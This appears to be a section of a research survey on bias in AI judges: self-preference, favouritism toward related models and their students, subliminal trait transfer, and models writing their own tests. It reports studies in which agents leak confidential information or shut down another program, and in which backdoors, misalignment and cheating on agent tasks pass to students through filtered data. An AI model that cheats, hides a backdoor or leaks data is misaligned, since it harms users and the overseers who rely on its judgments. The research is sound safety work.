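Here γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. If leniency is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the judge gives an answer that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.40 when a model from another family wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

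In one study, human raters scored 5,364 answers by nine models. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but about as large as the score gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

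This method depends on the human ratings capturing quality. The three raters per answer agreed only modestly, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect). If a judge scores its own answer higher for a real merit that the raters missed, the regression can count that as self-preference. The team also excluded potentially harmful requests from its prompts, so the estimates provide little evidence about how judges treat their own refusals. A side analysis of an older dataset, in which harmlessness was one of five rated qualities, found self-preference in both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 but gave no separate result for harmlessness.

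*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which avoid the need for a human reference. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. But judges also tended to favour their own answers when they were objectively worse. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) built on that last result.

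### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues studied rubric grading, in which a judge decides whether an answer meets each of several criteria. To test whether judges favour their own answers even on such narrow questions, the team measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided this overestimation rate on the judge's own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is in general.

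Twelve judges graded answers against two sets of objective criteria. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. Eleven judges had ratios above 1 on IFEval, but the excess was statistically clear for only two. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and the judges had to say whether code would pass each test. Eight of the twelve clearly favoured their own code.

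GPT-5's ratio on the coding tests was 20, but the effect looks smaller when the ratio is read alongside the underlying rates for GPT-5 and three other judges.

| Judge | Own failures marked as passes | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 points |
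| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 points |

GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failing code, so the ratio has a very small denominator. GPT-oss-120B has a far higher ratio than Llama 4 Maverick, but Llama's extra leniency toward its own code is larger in percentage points. GPT-5's own code also failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, so passing 128 of those failures would add about two points to its score.

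The 36-point gap could arise because strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. Pombal's team therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one rival had failed. Test difficulty alone can't explain the results, because GPT-5 still passed its own failed answers 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as a large Qwen model's.

Shared error could explain why GPT-5 passes its own bad code. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code, it will probably misread the problem the same way when it checks the code, and so pass it without favouring its own work. The family results fit this explanation. GPT-oss-120B marked GPT-5's failures as passes at 9.0 times its rate for unrelated models, a higher ratio than for its own failures. Shared error and favouritism have the same effect for a developer who wants to know how many bad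 replies a related judge will miss.

The team then used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 human-written criteria, many of them subjective. No program can check these criteria, so the team used the majority vote of five judges from different model families as the answer key. After adjustment for each judge's overall leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points out of 100 and those of the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points. It was also the least accurate of the twelve judges on this benchmark. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points. The two Llama judges were less likely to pass their own failures than other models' failures.

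This answer key partly masked the bias it was meant to measure, because it included a vote from every judge's family. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five voters, had a ratio of 1.00. When the team rebuilt the key without votes from that model's family, its ratio rose to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Self-preference was also slightly stronger on negative criteria, which describe a fault and subtract points from the answer if met. When a judge graded its own answer, its odds of overlooking a fault rose by about 8% more than its odds of making a mistake on a positive criterion. The corresponding odds roughly doubled for criteria about emergency referrals, though the estimate is imprecise. Lists of safety violations are negative criteria, so the measurement would be worth repeating on them.

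Pombal and colleagues also tested whether a committee would help, combining the largest judge from each of five families by majority vote. On the coding tests, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20.2 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the changes were too uncertain to show an improvement for any member. The committee's ratios for Gemma and Llama code fell to 0.4 and 0.5, well below neutral. Differences in how easy each model's mistakes are to spot probably explain part of these low ratios, and may also explain part of GPT-5's remaining 4.2.

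On criteria that every model had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict. Since the correct verdict was always "failed", that agreement had to come from shared errors, which voting doesn't remove. The paper credits the committee's success mainly to including accurate judges, but its regression doesn't support this. The regression predicts how biased the members are when they judge alone, and that bias is higher in committees with more accurate members.

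### Holding the answer fixed

Another way to remove quality is to compare different judges on the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied candidates and judges, but no judge scored text that it had written itself, so the experiment measures family preference. On each of 194 prompts, all four judges compared all six pairs of candidates in both orders:

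194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

A candidate got 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If a judge picked a different winner when the order of the two answers changed, the pair counted as a tie. The judge's "support" for a candidate is the average of these scores.

The obvious way to measure family preference is to compare one judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, this is a row-wise comparison. Awuni's team instead recommends a column-wise comparison, between the support a candidate gets from its own family's judge and the support it gets from the other three judges. The two methods give very different results.

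| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Row-wise preference | Column-wise preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

By the row-wise measure, Qwen is strongly biased and Yi is fair. By the column-wise measure, they are equally biased. To see why, let *b* be how far a family's candidate is above or below average, and γ the extra support it gets from its own judge. Both are deviations that sum to zero over the four families, so the other three average −*b*/3 and −γ/3. Subtracting gives

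row-wise preference = 4/3 × (*b* + γ)

column-wise preference = 4/3 × γ.

Unlike the column-wise measure, the row-wise measure includes the candidate's quality. The row-wise scores correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' estimated ability, although four families are very few for a correlation. In this design, the row-wise score is just the judge's win rate for its own family on a different scale, because every judge gives the same total support.

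The column-wise preference averaged 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Part of that arises because the comparison judges favour their own families and so give less support to the family being measured. These judges gave their own families 0.551 on average, whereas impartial judges would give 0.50, so the lift relative to impartial judges is about 5 points.

Guessing can't explain most of these increases in support, because a judge that guesses moves a candidate's support toward 0.5. The Qwen and Llama judges moved their families' support further above 0.5, and the Gemma judge moved its family's support from below 0.5 to above it. Only Yi's increase, from 0.421 to 0.497, looks like the effect of guessing.

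Adding verdicts from two human annotators to the statistical model also left the family effect almost unchanged. The annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. Without Qwen as a judge, the average lift fell to 3.7 points. The judges also gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the answer order changed, and counting those pairs as ties hides any preference in them. On the remaining pairs the lift was 21.1 points, but these are a selected group that comes mostly from the more consistent judges, so that figure is not a better estimate.

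When one judge on a panel belonged to the same model family as one of the candidates, the panel's verdict differed from a balanced panel's in 18.5% of comparisons.

### Whether familiar text causes the preference

Language models assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges gave each token a typical probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own family and 0.25 in answers from other families. When the team added this difference to its statistical model, the coefficient for family preference fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

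The experiment didn't vary how predictable the answers were, so it can't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Shared training data could make a sibling's text easier to predict and also give both models the same idea of a good answer. Predictability would then statistically account for much of the effect without causing any of it. The percentage is also unreliable as a share, because adding a variable to the nonlinear model used here can rescale all the other coefficients, so the figures before and after are not strictly comparable. The measurement covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

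A causal test would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality constant. Chen and colleagues came fairly close to this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style. The DBG score then fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. This suggests that style matters, but rewriting may also have narrowed the quality gap between the answers, which by itself would lower the DBG score of a small judge whose verdicts are partly random.

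Familiarity probably doesn't fully explain why judges favor their own answers. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, judges still passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as failing code from other models.

### Medical answers, with and without names

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed-answer method to newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. The main measure was how much higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven did.

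All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest effect, at 2.94 places. Its win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's effect was only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers around second, so it had almost no room to move them up. The two Qwen models' answers usually ranked near the bottom, and the models moved their own answers up by 0.73 and 0.32 places. Guessing could explain those two small effects, since it pulls every answer toward the middle, but it can't explain Sol's, because Sol ranked its own answers well above the middle.

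Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which judge was right about any one of them. But the judges can't all be right about their own answers, because they ranked them 3.4 on average, while the average of places one to eight is 4.5.

Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can depend on how researchers measure it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point rubric scale, which alone would suggest the opposite of self-preference. Yet it ranked those answers above 93.7% of their competitors. It probably graded all answers strictly, but its own less strictly than the rest.

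Judges from the same family placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average combines how each judge ranks its own answer with how it ranks its sibling's. The two published averages still allow a rough estimate of each. Let *s* be the lift a judge gives its own answer and *f* the lift it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. The family result gives (*s* + *f*)/2 = 1.27. In the main result, one of the seven comparison judges is a sibling, so *s* − *f*/7 = 1.22. Solving these equations gives a lift of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. If both averages cover the same questions with the same weights, replacing a judge with its sibling would remove very little of the bias.

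When the team repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with model names attached, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard against self-preference.

### Judging choices instead of text

Chae and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and had each model choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no text, so a judge had no writing style to recognise. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the source model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

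Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Self-preference was still 0.18 points in a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything the same scores, and without them the effect was 0.003 points. Like guessing, flat scoring can make a model appear to favour itself, because the model doesn't mark down its own weak selections when other judges do.

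That makes dropping the two judges reasonable, but "no self-preference" is still a strong conclusion. The team also analyzed all ten judges together, letting the effect differ between them. The average effect was again 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The judges varied widely, so the data are compatible with no average effect or a moderate one.

In a second experiment, the team told judges where a selection came from, sometimes falsely. They paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, and the true source made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six of them gave higher scores under the "own"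 label and lower scores under the "other" label.

The team repeated this with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ most in what the judges saw. A medical answer contains style, formatting, reasoning and factual claims, any of which could appeal to the model that produced them, whereas a list of ready-made sentences shows only the model's choices. The disappearance of blind self-preference in the story task is therefore consistent with style being a major cause, as Chen and colleagues' rewriting experiment also suggests. But the story task also removed the chance for a judge to repeat its own mistake. A judge that believes a false medical claim will probably approve of it in any style,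 and a repeated mistake is a plausible reason why GPT-5 passed its own failing code.

The story task counts somewhat against the idea that judges simply reward their own standards. Each model chose the ingredients it found most useful, but then showed no clear preference for those choices. This evidence is limited because some models chose quite different ingredients each time, so they may not have had stable standards to apply.

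The results on labels conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different labels and tasks. Ansari and colleagues showed judges the names of the models, and their paper doesn't mention telling a judge which name was its own. Chae and colleagues used the words "your own" and named no model. A judge may not identify its exact release name as its own, and a model's reputation can also affect scores. In an earlier study by Saraf and colleagues (2025), which Chae's team describes, the label "Claude" raised scores from several judges and "Gemini" lowered them. Such effects could hide how judges respond to being shown their own answers. The medical judges also ranked eight answers side by side and already favoured their own, while the story judges rated one selection at a time.

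Neither team tested the other's conditions. Researchers could separate the explanations by rewriting the medical answers in one style and then telling each judge, truthfully or falsely, which answer it had written. Until then, a developer who uses one model to write and grade safety data has reason to avoid prompts such as "review your previous reply", because the wording alone may raise the grade.

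## Experiments on students trained on data from the judge's relatives

A judge can also score a student too highly when the student was trained on data from the judge or one of its relatives. This effect is called preference leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named it in *Preference Leakage* and measured it in controlled experiments on general chat tasks. A few later experiments measured harmful behaviour, and another group studied traits that pass between models through data that look harmless.

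### Measuring preference leakage

Li's team used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both generators and judges. Each generator answered the same 30,000 prompts from a public collection. The team then trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, which made three students from each base model. They started from the raw pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's output.

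The students answered the questions in two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). All three judges then compared the answers of two students at a time, which had the same base model and differed only in whose answers they had learned from. Every judge saw the same text, which largely controls for quality.

Suppose a student wins a share *a* of comparisons under the judge it learned from and a share *b* under the judge its rival learned from. Its contribution to the preference leakage score is the distance of *a* from the average of the two, divided by that average:

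[*a* − (*a* + *b*)/2] ÷ [(*a* + *b*)/2] = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*).

The score is the mean of the two students' contributions. A student that wins 60% under its own judge and 40% under the other contributes 20%, and so does a student that wins 30% and 20%. The score is therefore not in percentage points.

On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The two contributions are 19.9% and 16.9%, which average to a score of 18.4%. The 18.3-point gap in win rates combines both judges' biases. If the biases were equal, each shifted the win rate by about nine points.

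The table gives the average score over both benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the team added later.

| Generators, which also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
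| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no detectable leakage with either base model. Because the score adds the two judges' biases, a zero could mean that neither judge is biased or that one favours its student and the other marks its student down. The results for the original three pairs are consistent with Gemini being responsible for nearly all the bias. Human annotators who compared answers to 100 questions also found Gemini the most biased toward its students and Llama the least. But the pair of GPT-4o and Claude scored above 10%, so Gemini can't be responsible for all of it.

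### Closer relatives and different training methods

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the generator and judge were related, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, new student trained on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, new student trained on different prompts | 22.3% |
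| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The inheritance results, 19.3% and 22.3%, matter most for anyone checking a dataset's origins. In these experiments, a Mistral model trained on text from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a fresh Mistral model. The new student was never trained on the judge's text, but the score was almost as high as if it had been. A developer who checked only the generator's name would see Mistral and conclude that it was unrelated to the judge.

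The drop within families is harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same-series cases, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged the different-series cases. The team attributes the lower score of 2.8% for different series to differences in architecture and training data. But the older judges were also weaker, and more guessing alone would lower the score.

The training method also made a large difference. The 23.6% came from ordinary fine-tuning on the generator's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers marked better and worse, gave 5.2%. Putting four of the generator's answers in the student's prompt, without training on them, gave −2.7%.

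The DPO experiment changed the generator's role as well as the training method. The generator wrote no answers and only picked the better of two existing ones, so it acted as a labeller. Much safety data is made this way, with one model labelling text that others wrote, so the 5.2% may be a closer guide to such data than the 23.6%. But choosing the better of two chat replies is a different task from marking a reply unsafe.

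The team diluted the data by replacing part of the generator's answers with human-written text or other models' answers, keeping the total at 30,000. The score fell gradually as the generator's share shrank, and the team found no threshold below which leakage disappeared. Smaller students also tended to score modestly higher, with 26.8% for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 23.4% for an eight-billion-parameter one.

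### What the judges respond to

One possible cause is that judges recognise their students. Li and colleagues asked each judge which of two responses came from a model trained on its data, and none could tell reliably. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's result is so far below chance that it may have been telling the texts apart but attributing them to the wrong model.

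The students' answers nevertheless differed enough for BERT, a small and much older language model, to learn to identify which of three students had written an answer. Its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 33% by chance.

To test whether those traces influenced the verdicts, the team had a Qwen model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of surface feature at a time. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was removed, 9.8% when the formatting was removed and 11.2% when the wording was removed. For Llama and Gemini, removing either the style or the formatting lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, while removing the wording barely changed it.

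The experiment changed style and formatting directly, so it is good evidence that they cause part of the leakage. But at least half of the effect survived each rewrite. What remained could come from surface features that the other rewrites would have removed. Alternatively, the student may have learned the judge's standards for a good answer, in which case restyling its replies before grading would not help.

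Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing. The team also used GPT-4o to sort the judges' stated reasons into categories, and found more leakage under "fairness and responsibility" than under completeness. The first of these categories includes whether an answer considers risks and consequences, which is the closest the study comes to examining safety.

### Attempts to correct the judge

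Li's team tested five corrections on answer pairs that people had already compared, with GPT-4 as the judge. The team measured "error bias", the difference between how often the judge picks the target model's answer when people preferred the other and how often it rejects the target's answer when people preferred it.

| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
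| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Subtracting an estimate from similar comparisons (contextual calibration) | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration was the only method that helped much, and it needs a separate set of similar comparisons to estimate the bias. A judge with a low error bias can still be inaccurate, because a judge that made many mistakes, split equally between the two directions, would have an error bias of zero.

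The test may not have measured preference leakage. The paper's main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. The appendix adds that the other answer came from GPT-4 itself, and names GPT-4 as the target. In that case the experiment reduced self-preference, and a judge's preference for its students' answers could respond differently.

Another option is to replace the judge, but the rule for choosing a replacement has to consider which model generated the student's training data. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without labelled data, cites preference leakage and excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. Under that rule, GPT-4o could still grade a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers, an arrangement in which Li and colleagues found leakage.

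Evidence that leakage distorts public rankings is weak. The team compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which GPT-4 judges, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT models' output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. That is four places in total across three versions of one model, and the two rankings could differ for many other reasons.

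The controlled experiments provide much stronger evidence, though the size of the effect varies. For example, rewording the judges' instructions raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%. The main judges are all from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a current judge would favour its students.

### Newer tests with safety measures

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, used nearly the same design to measure a safety outcome. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote about 1,000 harmless records of an AI agent using software tools, from identical tasks and instructions. Dixit trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each set, then placed the students in a simulated workplace where they could leak confidential information.

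With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, the student trained on Gemini's records leaked in 15.5% of runs, the one trained on Claude's records in 11.0%, and the untrained model in 4.6%. Claude therefore gave its own student the better grade, as preference leakage would predict. But the gap was similar when Dixit had a Gemini model judge the same outputs. If each judge had strongly favoured its own student, the gap should have narrowed or reversed under Gemini, so most of the difference was probably real. The paper gives no figures for the Gemini judge, so a small bias could remain. The result also comes from a single test prompt.

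*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent leakage, but its test could easily have missed it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching conversations for dental hygiene students. The team trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them, and several judges scored the coaches on seven qualities, including whether following the advice could cause harm.

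The team expected leakage to make Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores rise relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew. Out of 14 comparisons, three moved that way, six moved the opposite way and five showed no clear change. However, Claude wrote all the training data at every size, whereas Li's mixing experiment varied the generator's share of the data. If 1,000 examples were enough to produce the full effect, adding more would not have increased it.

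Comparing judges on the same coaches is more informative. With the largest training set, the Claude judge gave both coaches 0.97 out of 1 for safety. Three judges unrelated to Claude gave them between 0.92 and 0.99, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them 0.82. Claude's scores fall within the range of the first three, so it looks lenient toward its students only when compared with GPT-6.1 Sol alone. No dental expert graded the advice, so the correct score is unknown.

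### Training data from one model or several

If the danger comes from depending on one generator, using several might reduce it. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this by training Llama 3.1 models on answers to about 15,000 ordinary questions. The answers came from people, from one Llama 3.1 model, or from a mix of four models that included Llama. They gave the students harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the percentage of replies rated 4 or 5.

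| Source of the training answers | 8B student, plain | 8B student, jailbreak | 70B student, plain | 70B student, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1 | 38 | 5 | 14 |
| People | 47 | 54 | 24 | 48 |
| One small Llama | 4 | 66 | 8 | 64 |
| Four small models | 2 | 59 | 2 | 40 |
| One medium Llama | – | – | 6 | 22 |
| Four medium models | – | – | 5 | 29 |
| One large Llama | – | – | 4 | 30 |
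| Four large models | – | – | 6 | 51 |

Mixing data from several generators was safer when the generators were small. With medium and large generators, the mixed data made the 70B student more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several strong models may teach the student conflicting rules about what to refuse. Training on human-written answers did by far the most damage on plain requests, so avoiding model-written data would not have protected these students.

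The judge was related to every student in the table and had written the "one medium Llama" data. The student trained on that data had the lowest jailbreak rate of any retrained model, 22%. Preference leakage could have lowered that figure. But this student was also a copy of the judge trained on its own answers, so the training probably changed it little, which could also explain the low rate. The judge wasn't lenient toward all Llama-trained students, since it rated 64% of one such student's replies as seriously harmful. Schaffelder and Gatt didn't use a second judge or have people check the ratings, so both explanations remain possible.

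They also tested how the training affected the students as judges. Each student compared summaries of 100 news articles, and the original Llama model of the same size had written some of the summaries. The bias score was the student's average preference for Llama's summaries minus its average preference for the others. The 8B model's score fell from 0.26 before training to 0.19 with single-source data, 0.16 with mixed data and −0.01 with human data. The 70B model's score fell from 0.24 to between 0.12 and 0.18 with single-source data, about 0.12 with mixed data and 0.06 with human data.

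After training on human data, the small 8B judge chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time. Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that the human data removed its bias. But guessing would produce the same result, so the training may instead have removed the judge's ability to compare summaries.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Preference leakage depends at least partly on visible features such as style. Models can also pass on traits through data in which people see nothing relevant, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a generator to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators, and train a student on them. The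 student becomes more likely to answer "cats" when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud's team found that the effect occurred only when the generator and student shared a base model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work traced the effect to a small number of "divergence tokens", positions where generators with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student during training mostly removed the effect.

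The effect can weaken or disappear when the prompt or training method changes. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a generator with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instructions in the prompt. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training at the best setting, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same instructions, but in only 12.9% when the test left them out. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. It disappeared when the team trained all the weights. Nief's team concludes that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, at least in the open models it could examine. Cloud's team had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, whose training method is not public.

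Sharing a base model is also a matter of degree. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on transfer between versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining. Transfer depended on how susceptible each version was, with an adjustment for how close together the two versions were. A formula based on these factors explained 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out tests.

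Harmful traits can also pass between models in this way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove misaligned outputs from a misaligned generator's data. Students trained on the remaining data still became misaligned, though less so than the generator. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and of a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, but the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up. Rewriting the data doesn't necessarily prevent transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a generator that preferred dolphins paraphrased text faithfully, and training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points. When the text contradicted that preference, the rise was still 18.1 points.

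Dixit found that filtering also failed when the teacher and student came from different families. Gemini wrote agent records that included harmful actions, such as shutting down another program, and then removed those actions itself. The Llama student trained on the original records leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs, and the student trained on the filtered records did so in 24.6%. The 15.5% in the earlier comparison came from a student trained on records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start. Because the teacher and student had different bases, the mechanism may differ from Cloud's. Dixit suggests that the choice or order of tools carried the trait. Repeating the test with a filter from another family would be worthwhile, because Gemini may have missed patterns it had produced.

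A judge can transmit a trait even if the student never sees text the judge wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen models write lists of numbers or invented syllables. A judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored the lists, and training made high-scoring lists more likely. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the student's preference shifted detectably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by a few per cent.

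Further experiments used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In six of the twelve, the student's preferences had shifted by the end of training, four times toward the judge's trait and twice away from it. The judges scored the student's text by the probability they assigned to it rather than by writing verdicts, so the result may not apply to a judge that marks replies safe or unsafe.

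In the animal experiments, Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in the other family or from larger judges in either family. A developer who trains a student on a judge's scores could therefore lower this risk by choosing a judge with a different base model. That choice would not prevent preference leakage, because GPT-4o and Gemini favoured students built on Mistral and Qwen.

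## Experiments in which one model supplies the test or its answer key

A model can supply a test's questions, the labels used as its answer key, and the scores for open-ended replies. The experiments on self-preference and preference leakage mostly kept the questions fixed and studied the scores. Safety benchmarks often use models for all three. In CompanionSafe, for example, several models wrote the dialogues and Claude Sonnet 5 supplied the answer key.

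The controlled experiments in this section varied who wrote the questions or the answer key. They used mathematics, general knowledge, translation and web search. A few smaller checks, described last, used safety data.

### Models that take their own tests

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what they call self-bias, the extra credit a model gets on a test it wrote itself. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write a mathematics test and a language understanding test, with answers. All seven models then took every test, along with two human-made benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

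Some of the tests were harder than others, so the team divided each model's accuracy by the group's average accuracy on the same test. A relative score of 1 is average. Then

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-made test.

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60% on a test, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points.

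Some of the models had probably seen the human-made benchmarks during training. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. The self-bias measured for individual models is therefore unreliable, because a model with an inflated score on MATH will seem to do badly on every other test. The average self-bias is more reliable because the seven models were the comparison group, so their relative scores on any one test average exactly 1, however many of them had seen it. An average self-bias of 0.103 therefore means that models scored about 10% above the group average on their own tests.

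### Questions, wording and labels

To find the cause, Yuan's team let each model supply one part of the test at a time. For wording, they had the model paraphrase the human-made questions and kept the human labels. For labels, they had the model answer the human-made questions and used its answers as the key. For questions, they had the model write new ones. People were supposed to reword and answer these, but that would have taken too much work, so the team used OpenAI's o3-mini instead.

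| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Labels only | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The team attributes 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels. These are shares of the summed biases from labels, questions and wording, and in both subjects that sum exceeds the bias of the whole test, possibly because the models mislabelled more of the human-made questions than of their own. That would exaggerate the effect of labels, so the percentages are rough, but labels alone produced several times as much bias as questions or wording.

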